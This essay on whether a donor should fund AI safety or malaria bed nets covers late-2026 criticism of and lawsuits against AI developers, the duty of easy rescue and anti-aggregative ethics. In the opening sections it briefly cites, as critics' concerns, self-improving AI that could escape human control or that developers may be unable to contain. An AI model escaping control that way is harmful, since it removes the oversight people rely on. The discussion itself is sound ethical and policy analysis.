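On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center specifically accuses Anthropic of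 presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Soares signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

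People who disagree about almost everything else can evidently unite to condemn a company. The statement doesn't call for a halt or any particular law, so the signatories didn't have to agree on what should happen next. Verdon and Soares would have been very unlikely to both sign a statement that did. Several signatories also run their own technology companies.

The signatories single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, although they say its rivals are racing too. Their complaint is therefore partly about honesty. If Anthropic stopped presenting itself that way, that part of the complaint would no longer apply, but the danger would be the same.

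Anthropic had already answered a similar charge from the researcher who accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. This reply is relevant to the question of which company is least dangerous, but it doesn't answer the objection that no company may impose a risk of this size.

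### Protests and lawsuits

Other critics want a halt across the industry. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against data centres in the United States in July 2026, though people also oppose data centres for local reasons such as noise and electricity prices. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports that protesters displayed messages outside Anthropic's headquarters before its share sale.

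On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a court in San Francisco to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair competition, which allows courts to forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they consider unlawful:

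- making AI systems that improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in law means an interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they cite past incidents and the harm that future models could do. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

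This legal claim is close to the moral argument that imposing a grave risk is wrong before anyone gets hurt. Under that argument, everyone exposed to the risk has a complaint, even if they have lost nothing so far. But California lets private plaintiffs use its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves, which is probably why the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that AI threatens. Even a complete victory would restrain only five companies, so a funder who wants to reduce risk would also have to consider what developers elsewhere would do.

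Some states are asking for less than a complete halt. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

Companies that slow down voluntarily may face lawsuits as well. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. Some of the same companies are thus being sued both for agreeing to slow down and for refusing to stop. A law that required every developer to slow down would protect them from suits over agreeing to slow down. Such a law became easier to imagine after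 the November elections. Democrats won control of Congress, and candidates who back AI regulation did well, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

### Whether the right to life obliges states to act

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI. They consider the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, a general principle of international law. Under this principle, governments shouldn't postpone preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. Human rights law also requires states to protect people's lives, not merely to refrain from killing them. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must act against the risk of extinction from AI even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

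The argument doesn't depend on showing that developers are acting wrongly. If it is sound, a government that does nothing breaches its own duty, and campaigners have a complaint against that government as well as against the companies. But lawyers dispute what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and a duty to regulate doesn't necessarily require a government to halt development.

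The right to life doesn't obviously make AI risk the higher priority either. In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, included malaria among the threats to life that governments should address. It also held that governments must restrain companies on their territory whose activities foreseeably threaten the lives of people abroad. These duties suggest that the American government must protect Congolese families from American AI companies, while the Congolese government is primarily responsible for protecting them from malaria. That division may be sensible for governments, but a private donor can't use it to decide which government's failure to make up for.

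### What condemnation gains and costs

Calling AI development wrong makes for a simple message. A campaigner can tell people that a company is endangering their children without asking them to care about trillions of possible future lives. If the risk to living people is high enough, she can make her case without appealing to future lives or accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The accusation adds a demand that a particular person or company stop, and puts the burden on them to justify continuing.

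Moral arguments can persuade people, but may also make them less willing to compromise. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which American adults read messages against hiring algorithms or technologies for detecting crime. Both moral and non-moral messages turned people against the technologies. The moral messages also made people see the issue in more moral terms and lowered their willingness to compromise, while the non-moral ones made them see it in less moral terms. The effects could differ for AI risk, since extinction is a much graver matter than a hiring algorithm.

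A campaigner for a halt may welcome supporters who refuse to compromise, but they are less useful to someone negotiating a law that would cut the risk by two-thirds. Still, refusing a compromise is sometimes right. For example, a bill that set modest safety standards but shielded developers from liability might make the remaining risk harder to challenge.

Campaigners who condemn AI companies can also lose access to them. Companies decide which outsiders can test their unreleased models, and they are unlikely to invite people who call their staff accomplices. Some groups can specialise in criticism while others work with the companies, but a company may not distinguish carefully between them. If condemning AI developers became a sign of belonging to one political party, the other party might defend the developers. The breadth of the coalition against Anthropic suggests that this hadn't happened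 by November 2026.

A donor can limit these downsides by condemning AI development without vilifying everyone involved. The donor can say, without contradiction, that AI developers should stop and that many of their employees are trying to make things better.

### What campaigners may not do

Anyone who opposes AI development because it violates a constraint has to observe constraints too. The most relevant one in everyday campaigning is the constraint against deceit. Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. A leaflet that reported this as a 25% chance of extinction would be misleading, since things could go very badly without everyone dying. Recruiting more supporters wouldn't justify the leaflet, because it would use people's trust for an end they haven't agreed to.

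Violence is much harder to justify. People may use force to defend others only if it is necessary, is proportionate to the threat and has a real prospect of success. Campaigners can still vote, sue, protest and lobby, so violence isn't necessary. It also has no real prospect of success, because other people and companies would continue the work, and governments might respond by protecting the industry. An attack could also be disproportionate, because it could injure people who have little or no responsibility for the danger.

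A threat to everyone alive would not justify every act meant to stop it. Even philosophers who allow exceptions to moral constraints to avert a catastrophe usually require that nothing else would avert it, and an act that wouldn't avert it can't qualify. A campaigner who harmed people because she believed the results would be better overall would also be using the same excuse as the developers.

Leading opponents of AI development reject violence. PauseAI organises protests in several countries and requires them to be peaceful. Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience, describes itself as non-violent. Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce an international ban, with military force as a last resort, but he has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals and argued that it would not prevent extinction. Campaigners also have a practical reason for restraint. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg,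 Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports experiments in which participants were less willing to support movements whose protests were harmful or highly disruptive.

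## Whether the duty of easy rescue extends to preventing catastrophes

Almost everyone accepts premise 5, the duty of easy rescue, when a child is drowning in a shallow pond. The argument from rescue works only if the duty also covers providing bed nets for strangers in another country. But if the duty extends that far, it may also cover work that prevents a catastrophe, in which case it no longer clearly favours direct aid.

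### Singer's argument

Peter Singer introduced the pond in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which he began writing in November 1971, when at least nine million people from East Bengal had become destitute refugees. His argument has three premises:

- Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
- If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
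- People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving money to relief organisations, without a comparable sacrifice.

Singer concludes that people who can afford to give act wrongly if they don't. The principle in his second premise is very demanding, since it requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them about as much suffering as it relieved. His weaker principle requires us to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who buys new clothes just to look well dressed violates even the weaker principle, since the money could have fed somebody. Singer counts doing something that is wrong in itself as a sacrifice, so neither principle requires Maria to run over Wilfred, and people who believe in constraints can accept both.

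Singer extends the duty to rescue a child drowning in a pond to helping refugees in Bengal by arguing that distance makes no moral difference. Relief workers can direct a donor's money to a refugee almost as effectively as the donor could help someone on her own street. He also argues that her duty is no weaker when millions of other people could help instead.

These principles require a donor to give, but they are less helpful for deciding where. If she funds AI safety, she gives up the chance to save children with bed nets. That is a morally significant sacrifice, so the weaker principle doesn't require her to fund AI safety. If AI safety work also saves lives, the weaker principle doesn't require her to buy nets either, for the same reason. The stronger principle favours whichever cause prevents more harm, so she still has to compare expected results.

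### Distance, emergencies and repeated demands

Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to Singer's essay lists three objections, based on salience, repeatability and emergencies. Other philosophers maintain that distance does matter.

Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die* defends Singer's conclusion. In one case, a driver refuses to take a wounded stranger to hospital because the blood would ruin the car's leather seats. In another, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF asking for a donation that would save children's lives. People condemn the driver and excuse the person who ignores the letter, although the driver would have paid more and done less good. Unger thinks people react differently because the stranger's need is more conspicuous, and that this makes no moral difference.

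Frances Kamm objects that such pairs of cases differ in too many ways to show that distance is irrelevant. She imagines that only one person can save a drowning child, by putting $500 into a machine that scoops the child out. Kamm thinks this person's duty is stronger if the child is nearby than if the child is in a distant part of the country. She doubts that salience explains the difference, since someone with extraordinary eyesight could see a faraway stranger's need vividly without acquiring the duty of a person standing next to the stranger. If Kamm is right, the duty to buy nets for a family in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is weaker than the duty to rescue the child in the pond. But an AI catastrophe would also kill the donor's neighbours, so distance counts less against AI safety than against nets.

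Violetta Igneski replied to Kamm that how strict a duty to help is depends on whether it is determinate. The passer-by at the pond has to do one particular thing for one particular child, whereas someone with a general duty to help the poor can choose whom to help, when and how. This makes the duty to buy nets less strict, and the duty to fund AI safety less strict still, because experts disagree about which projects reduce the risk. But the freedom to choose how to help doesn't entitle a donor to ignore how much good each option does.

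Emergencies may also differ from chronic need. Aksel Sterri and Ole Martin Moen defend emergency norms as informal insurance, in which people accept a small burden of rescuing others in return for the prospect of being rescued. Malaria aid fits this model less well, because malaria kills children every year and the families at risk are in no position to rescue the donor. Preventing an AI catastrophe fits better in one respect, since everyone is at risk and would gain if somebody prevented it. But prevention may take decades of work, which is a much larger burden than wading into a pond.

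Travis Timmerman objects with a case of repeated rescues. Hackers take $200 from Lisa's account every five minutes until she reaches her bank. On her way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child she could save in five minutes, and this happens every day for the rest of her life. Each rescue costs her only $200, but Timmerman thinks she may at least once look after her own interests and let a child drown. Garrett Cullity similarly argues that we should consider how much a person has already sacrificed, instead of considering each further gift in isolation. He adds that it can't be wrong for helpers to have friendships and projects of their own, since we help people partly so that they can have these things.

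Cullity and Timmerman may be right that Singer's stronger principle is too demanding. Their objection affects how much the donor must give, but she has already set aside her million.

### When someone must help effectively if she helps at all

In *The Rules of Rescue*, Theron Pummer argues that people are sometimes free not to help, but must help effectively if they do. Suppose two strangers are trapped in a burning building, and anyone who goes in will suffer terrible burns. A passer-by is allowed to stay outside. But if she goes in and could bring out both strangers as easily as one, it would be wrong to bring out only one. Likewise, a donor who was free to keep her money may still act wrongly if she gives it to a charity that saves half as many people as another would.

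This rule doesn't depend on act consequentialism, the view that an act's results alone determine whether it is right. According to the review of *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer quickly dismisses that view and relies heavily on intuitions about invented cases, and his explanations are of limited value to readers who don't share those intuitions.

Pummer's rule is easiest to apply within a cause. If two charities distribute bed nets equally well and one does it at half the price, the donor should choose the cheaper one. The rule is harder to apply when the choice is between nets and AI safety, even if the chance of catastrophe is high enough for safety work to save more living people in expectation. The rescuer in the fire knows that she will bring out two people, whereas the donor to AI safety will almost certainly save nobody. To use the rule, the donor must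 first decide whether a tiny chance of saving everyone counts as saving more people.

### Victims nobody can identify

The passer-by can see the child she is saving. A donor who buys bed nets never learns whom she saved, because nobody can tell which of the children under the nets would otherwise have died. We know who the victims of an extinction would be, since everyone alive would die, but nobody knows whether it will happen.

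People care more about victims they can identify. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, call this the identified lives effect and say that it leads societies to favour treatment over prevention. They give the example of 33 Chilean miners whom a cave-in trapped underground in 2010. The government spent an estimated $10–20 million to rescue them, although many more cost-effective safety measures had gone unfunded. At $5,500 a life, the same money spent on malaria nets would save roughly 1,800 to 3,600 people. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, notes that people also think they have stronger obligations to identified victims.

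Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, observes that we owe some duties to a particular person, who is wronged if we break them. If you send out an SOS and I ignore it, I wrong you. It is harder to say whom a donor wrongs by not buying bed nets, since no child can show that a net from that donor would have saved him.

On one view, a donor owes something to each child at risk of malaria, because a bed net would improve that child's prospects. Judging by GiveWell's figures for Guinea, nets save about one in 1,100 of the people they protect. The child drowning in the pond will certainly die without help, so on this view he has a far stronger claim than any child who needs a net. The donor might then have to pay to treat children already dying of malaria, even if nets would save more lives for the same money.

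Anyone who rejects AI safety because its beneficiaries are only statistical has a problem, because the same objection applies to bed nets. It applies less strongly to them, since a net does far more for the person who sleeps under it. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, $1 million of safety work improves each living person's chance of survival by one in two million.

Other philosophers deny that identifying the victim matters so much. The hostage Zeta was in equal danger whether or not anyone could see which box she was in. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, says that views based on people's prospects give moral weight to irrelevant information about identity. Suikkanen's alternative considers both the harm people eventually suffer and the risks they live with. On this view, the child who would have died without a net has a strong complaint, even though nobody knows which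 child it is. But the victims of an AI catastrophe would have strong complaints too, so the view supports the case for nets without excluding AI safety.

*Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) defends doing what is best in expectation for everybody. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and Hare thinks many such dealings can add up to dealing with a group. A donor could therefore give bed nets to a whole village because this improves every child's prospects. But this doesn't tell her whether to buy the nets or fund AI safety, because neither is best for everybody. The children have better prospects if she buys nets, while most other people have slightly better prospects if she funds safety work.

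### A tiny chance of making a difference

The passer-by at the pond is almost certain to save the child, but someone who buys a single net has only about one chance in a thousand of saving a life, judging by the Guinea figures. This difference disappears if she buys enough nets. Although most of them will not save a child, $1 million of nets is almost certain to save many people.

Money for AI safety doesn't work this way, because either everyone benefits from it or nobody does. On the estimates used earlier, if the risk of catastrophe is 5%, $1 million has a one-in-two-million chance of preventing one, and $1 billion has only a one-in-2,000 chance.

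Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013), in *Preventing human extinction*, point out that no sane person would ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown. That is a good reply to someone who says extinction is too unlikely to worry about, but it doesn't fully answer a donor who thinks AI is very dangerous but doubts that her money will change anything.

Suppose a button has a one-in-two-million chance of saving everyone on earth from certain death, and pressing it requires no sacrifice. Refusing to press it would be monstrous, so a duty of rescue can apply even when success is extremely unlikely. Now suppose the passer-by can reach the button only by leaving the child in the pond. Many people would save the child, although pressing the button would save 4,000 people in expectation. The low odds don't remove the duty to help, but they may weaken it when someone else needs help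 that is almost certain to work.

### Many other helpers

Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond may be the only person nearby, whereas millions of people could pay for bed nets or AI safety. Singer considers the argument that he need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He replies that most people won't give £5, so the refugees won't have enough.

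Singer thinks that other people's gifts matter, because those who give later will know how much is still needed and need not give more than that. Both bed nets and AI safety now have large funders, so a donor should ask what remains to be done in each. The number of people who could help but don't gives her no reason to prefer either cause.

Having many helpers can make each person's small chance of success less discouraging. If 500 volunteers search a forest for a lost child, each will probably find nothing, but that is a poor reason not to search. A donor to AI safety could see herself as one of the searchers. The comparison works best if the whole search has a good chance of succeeding, and nobody knows whether AI safety work does. Malaria charities have much better evidence that their joint effort saves lives.

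### People who may never exist

A donor's bed nets will protect some children who are born after she pays for them. This doesn't matter much to the duty of rescue, since most of those children will exist and need protection whether or not she gives. People who would be born centuries from now are in a different position, because if humanity dies out before then, they will never exist or need anything.

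Beckstead and colleagues think the loss of future generations would be by far the worst thing about extinction, worse than the deaths of billions of people. They use the example of the Toba supervolcano, which erupted about 70,000 years ago and may have nearly wiped out humanity. Some 100 billion people have lived since then. If the eruption had killed everyone, they argue, the suffering it caused would have been trivial compared with the loss of all those lives.

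They reject the view that nobody can benefit from being brought into existence. They argue that existence can clearly be bad for someone, such as a child who would have several painful diseases and die very young. If existence could harm people but never benefit them, it would seem wrong to have any children, because every child might suffer and nothing could make up for that risk. A commenter on the article replied that a person who is never conceived is no worse off.

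Even if existence is a benefit, withholding it doesn't seem like leaving a child to drown in a pond. A couple who decide against having a happy child have not failed to rescue anyone. There may be other reasons to prevent extinction. Mogensen reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers appeal to the number of good lives still to come, while others think humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving. But neither reason involves saving a particular person from harm. The duty of easy rescue therefore gives a donor reason to protect people from an AI catastrophe if those people are alive now or will be born before it happens, but little reason to ensure that later generations exist.

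Singer's concern about extinction goes beyond the duty of rescue. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) say that even someone who doubts that possible people count should give them some weight, for example 10% of that of an existing person, because the doubt could be mistaken. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the future, the donor's $1 million saves a million lives. At 10%, those lives would count as 100,000, which is still far more than nets would save. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer add the condition that we need some understanding of what will reduce the risk.

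The 2013 article also left open whether preventing extinction should take priority over helping the global poor, and Singer has since expressed doubts. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety Rather Speculative Long-Termism* (2019) answered some of them by arguing that AI safety deserves money even at the expense of charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. In a 2021 essay, *The Hinge of History*, Singer warned that focusing on extinction can make present suffering seem unimportant, and he preferred to reduce the risk in ways that also help people now. His views are consistent, since someone can think extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still doubt that a given donation will prevent it.

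### Whether people should care less about the far future

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener gives a different reason to help people alive now. He accepts for the sake of argument that spending on AI safety could do enormous good in the far future, but denies that we should care as much about people who will live then as about our contemporaries.

Riedener doesn't think distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow. He also doesn't think appealing to kinship, friendship or gratitude is enough. These ties give us extra reason to help some people, but we should still care considerably about strangers, and a quadrillion strangers would outweigh almost anyone else.

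His own argument assumes that a good life contains several kinds of objective good, such as friendship and achievement, and that life in the far future will be radically unlike ours. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen but has never experienced the clarity of mind she praises. Her life seems inauthentic because she devotes it to something whose value she doesn't really appreciate. A donor who tries to benefit people in a million years has a similar problem. Those people might enjoy an art form that only people who can sense magnetic fields understand. The donor can hope that their lives go well but has little idea what that would involve. A donor to Oxfam at least knows what kinds of things make people's lives go well today.

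Riedener also thinks that benefiting the far future adds less meaning to the donor's life. In one example, Egan donates sperm and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Both contributed to this, but it adds more meaning to Djamila's life because Imani's interests and virtues reflect the care she took. Someone who funds AI safety is even further from the people of the distant future than Egan is from Imani, since countless events she can't foresee will shape their lives.

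One could object that a donor who thinks this way is self-indulgent. Riedener answers with the example of Kaya, a politician who wants to improve Eritrea's schools. She could do slightly more good by working as a consultant and donating to help animals on Chinese factory farms, but she stays in politics because she is committed to her fellow Eritreans. Her choice seems admirable rather than selfish. Still, the two options in this example do nearly the same amount of good. A drowning child has a claim to help even if rescuing him adds no meaning to the rescuer's life, and it is unclear why the same would not be true of people in the future.

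Another objection is that the future might not be so strange. Riedener considers a one-in-10,000 chance that our descendants will live much as we do. A project expected to affect a quadrillion people would still be expected to affect 100 billion people whose lives we could understand. He replies that even this estimate may be too high, and that the argument about meaning would apply anyway.

Riedener thinks people should spend much more on the long-term future than they do, but needn't treat their contemporaries as irrelevant, however many future lives are at stake, because someone who always put the far future first would become alienated from nearly everything she cares about. This argument is more persuasive as advice about how to live than as a rule for a single grant, since a donor could give her whole million to AI safety and still devote much of her life to other things.

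His argument also has little force against a donor who funds AI safety to protect people alive today, including the pupils in Kaya's schools, because she knows what they would lose.

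## The anti-aggregative case for direct aid

A donor who cares equally about people in every century can still conclude that bed nets come first, if she refuses to add up different people's claims. Adding them up, which philosophers call aggregation, lets many weak claims outweigh a strong one. A child at risk of malaria has a much stronger claim to a net than any one person has to a slightly lower risk of dying from AI. If the donor compares people one at a time, the child's claim is always stronger, even though billions of people would share the lower risk. Premises 6 and 7 of the argument from rescue depend on comparing claims in this anti-aggregative way.

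### Jones and the World Cup

The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon. Jones, a technician in a television transmitter room, has touched exposed wires and is getting very painful shocks, and he can't pull himself free. A colleague could free him by switching off the equipment, but this would interrupt the World Cup final broadcast for ten minutes. If the viewers' annoyance can be added together, a big enough audience would justify leaving Jones on the wires until the match ends. Scanlon thinks the colleague must free him at once, however many people are watching.

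Scanlon explains this by contractualism, which holds that an act can be justified to each person it affects if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. As Rethink Priorities explains, people may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for them personally, and they may not combine their objections. Jones can reject the principle "do whatever would make things go best" because it would leave him in agony. A viewer who objects to a principle that protects Jones can complain only of missing ten minutes of football. Philosophers call comparing objections one person at a time pairwise comparison, and Jones's objection is stronger than any single viewer's.

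Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, discusses a similar case, in which a bystander can save an unconscious man on a railway line only by making a trainload of passengers late. She reports two reasons for refusing to add up the delays. Nobody experiences the total delay, so no passenger has a complaint that could compete with the man's. It also seems disrespectful to the man to weigh small inconveniences against his life.

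Contractualists can still care about numbers when claims are equally strong. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or two others. Scanlon argues that if she saved the one, or tossed a coin, the second person in the pair could complain that she had acted as though he weren't there. A donor who accepts this should prefer a charity that saves 200 children to one that saves 100 for the same money.

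### When a weaker claim counts

On a fully anti-aggregative view, the strongest individual claim always takes priority. A doctor would have to save one person from death rather than any number of people from paraplegia. Many philosophers find this too strict and prefer partial aggregation, which allows weaker claims to add up if they are strong enough to be relevant. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, called his version Aggregate Relevant Claims.

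Under Voorhoeve's rule, the doctor first finds the strongest claim on each side and ignores any claim on the other side that is too weak by comparison. She then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total of the remaining claims, giving stronger claims more weight. A claim is stronger the more a person would gain from help and the worse off that person would be without it. The rule implies that preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving a life, but that preventing headaches never can.

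This seems to match what many people think. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% said that some number of paraplegias would outweigh a death but no number of headaches would. Another 31% said that no number of either would, and 4% said that enough of either would. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the question.

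To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve asks what a person may put before a stranger's life. Suppose a man has medicine that can either stop him from becoming paraplegic or cure a stranger's fatal illness. It would be admirable to give it away, but he may keep it. If it would only spare him a headache, he must give it away. So paraplegia is relevant to death and a headache isn't. Even people with headaches ought to agree that the stranger comes first.

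John Halstead suspects that such a test is rigged to produce the answers its supporters want. Voorhoeve replies that the judgments a moral principle explains can legitimately support it, provided that the principle also fits deeper ideals. The test does at least rest on a view nearly everyone holds, that people may give their own lives some extra weight, but not an unlimited amount.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

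Voorhoeve considers only cases in which the outcomes are certain. Curran extends the reasoning to risk by imagining a philanthropist, Arthur, who has enough money for one of two projects. He can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance.

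The research would reduce the expected number of deaths from 100 to 50, saving five times as many people in expectation as treating the ten patients. Curran argues that Arthur must still treat the patients rather than fund the research.

The patients' claims are far stronger when judged ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. Each patient goes from certain death to almost certain survival, whereas each citizen's chance of survival improves by one in two million. A strict anti-aggregationist can favor the patients on that basis alone. Someone who accepts partial aggregation also has to decide whether such tiny improvements can be added together and weighed against a patient's life.

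Curran answers with her Sacrifice Test, based on Voorhoeve's idea. A complaint about one harm is relevant to a complaint about another only if a person may avoid the first harm rather than save someone else from the second. In a case called Risky Rescue, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. No car is in sight, but there is a very small chance that one will appear and kill him if he crosses. Surely he must cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test, just as a headache does, so the 100 million claims are not relevant.

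Risky Rescue shows what one person owes another, but the number of people involved may still matter. If 100 million people each had to cross such a road to save ten children, and each crossing carried a one-in-two-million chance of death, about 50 of them would die. Harry's duty to cross doesn't obviously imply that somebody should send all of them across. Looking only at each person's prospects leaves out those 50 deaths, so one might hope that judging the case ex post, by how people eventually fare, would favour the research.

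Curran's most original point is that what Arthur can say to justify letting the ten patients die depends on whether the citizens' risks are independent. If they were, as with a disease that strikes people separately, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 citizens. He could then tell the patients that he let them die because more people would have died otherwise. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million citizens or none of them, and Arthur is almost certain that the research will save nobody. He would have to tell the patients that he let them die for a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

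There are still 100 million possible victims, and Curran counts a complaint from each, but she discounts it to a two-millionth of its full strength because the research makes such a small difference. Nobody may let another person die to avoid a one-in-two-million chance of dying themselves, so these complaints also fail the Sacrifice Test. The kind of risk therefore changes the answer only for people who judge ex post.

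| How Arthur decides | Everyone dies or nobody does | Each citizen faces a separate risk |
|---|---|---|
| By expected value | Fund the research | Fund the research |
| By anti-aggregation, ex ante | Treat the patients | Treat the patients |
| By anti-aggregation, ex post | Treat the patients | Fund the research |

A defender of the research could ask Arthur to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them by their probability. Death from AI is as bad as death from disease, so all 100 million complaints would count, and after the discount they would add up to 50 deaths. Curran replies with an example in which a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant would save many passengers a lot of time, but a plane has a minute chance of falling on the islander. If we ignored probability when deciding what is relevant, the islander's possible death would make the passengers' convenience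 irrelevant, and no plane could use the route. Her reply is convincing, since such a theory would also forbid most driving.

### From contractualism to bed nets

Arthur's patients will certainly die without treatment, but most children who receive a bed net would have survived anyway. The Rethink Priorities essay by Fischer and his collaborator deals with nets directly, in three steps.

Anti-aggregative arguments begin with harms that are certain to occur. If the colleague must free Jones however large the audience is, people should also prevent a few grave harms rather than a vast number of tiny ones.

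Fischer and his collaborator then apply the same reasoning to probabilities, judging claims ex ante. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Removing Amy's prevents half a death in expectation, and removing the others' prevents two. They think the rescuer should probably help Amy, because her claim is so much stronger than any of the others. But they think that if 1,000 people each had a 49% chance of dying, their claims could outweigh Amy's.

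Finally, they argue that nets and work on extinction risk differ in the same way as Amy and the 200, because a net considerably reduces one child's risk of death, while work on extinction risk slightly reduces everyone's. They think future people have even weaker claims, because any particular person is so unlikely to exist. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even a given couple is very unlikely to conceive a particular child. Kumar's point about nuclear waste casts doubt on this argument, since we can owe something to whoever will live in a place without knowing who that will be. Curran doesn't need the argument, because she assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as anyone else. She still finds those claims too weak, because people today have so little control over the distant future.

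On the earlier figures for nets and for a 5% chance of catastrophe, a child's claim to a net is about 1,800 times as strong as any one person's claim to $1 million of AI safety work. Amy's claim, by comparison, was only 50 times as strong as each of the others'. Fischer and his collaborator concede that AI safety would take priority if the risk to living people were high enough and the work reduced it by enough.

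But judging claims ex ante is an awkward way to defend bed nets. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines that 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk for all of them and save about 5,000 lives, but giving it to everyone would use up the money needed to cure one patient who already has the disease. Someone who judges ex ante should cure the patient, and for the same reason may have to prioritize treating dying children over buying nets.

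Nets do much better ex post. Malaria largely strikes children separately, so a donor who buys enough nets can expect to save many children, each with a claim as strong as a dying patient's. A donor who wants an anti-aggregative reason to buy nets should therefore judge ex post, even though Fischer and his collaborator judge ex ante.

### Heikkinen and Moreno on the far future

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, also judges claims ex ante, relying on a version of Frick's vaccine example. Heikkinen adds that work for the far future often offers each person a benefit that is smaller as well as less likely. In one example, Lisa must spend $1 million on medical treatment in the United States. Anti-aggregationists would have her save one life now rather than set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments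 over hundreds of years.

Heikkinen suggests that humanity's survival may be like Lisa's foundation. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people will benefit from existing, but each of them will plausibly benefit less than someone alive now would from escaping extreme poverty. This gives a donor another reason to discount the claims of future people. It doesn't weaken the claims of people alive today, who would die in an AI catastrophe.

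In Heikkinen's second example, Sarah can give $1 million either to GiveDirectly, which would distribute it as cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible anti-aggregative views favour GiveDirectly, but concedes that guaranteed benefits to known people cannot always come first. If they did, we would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one person we could name. To avoid this, Frick treats the strongest individual claim as only one of several things that matter. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the AI research does more good in expectation than the cash, but not overwhelmingly more.

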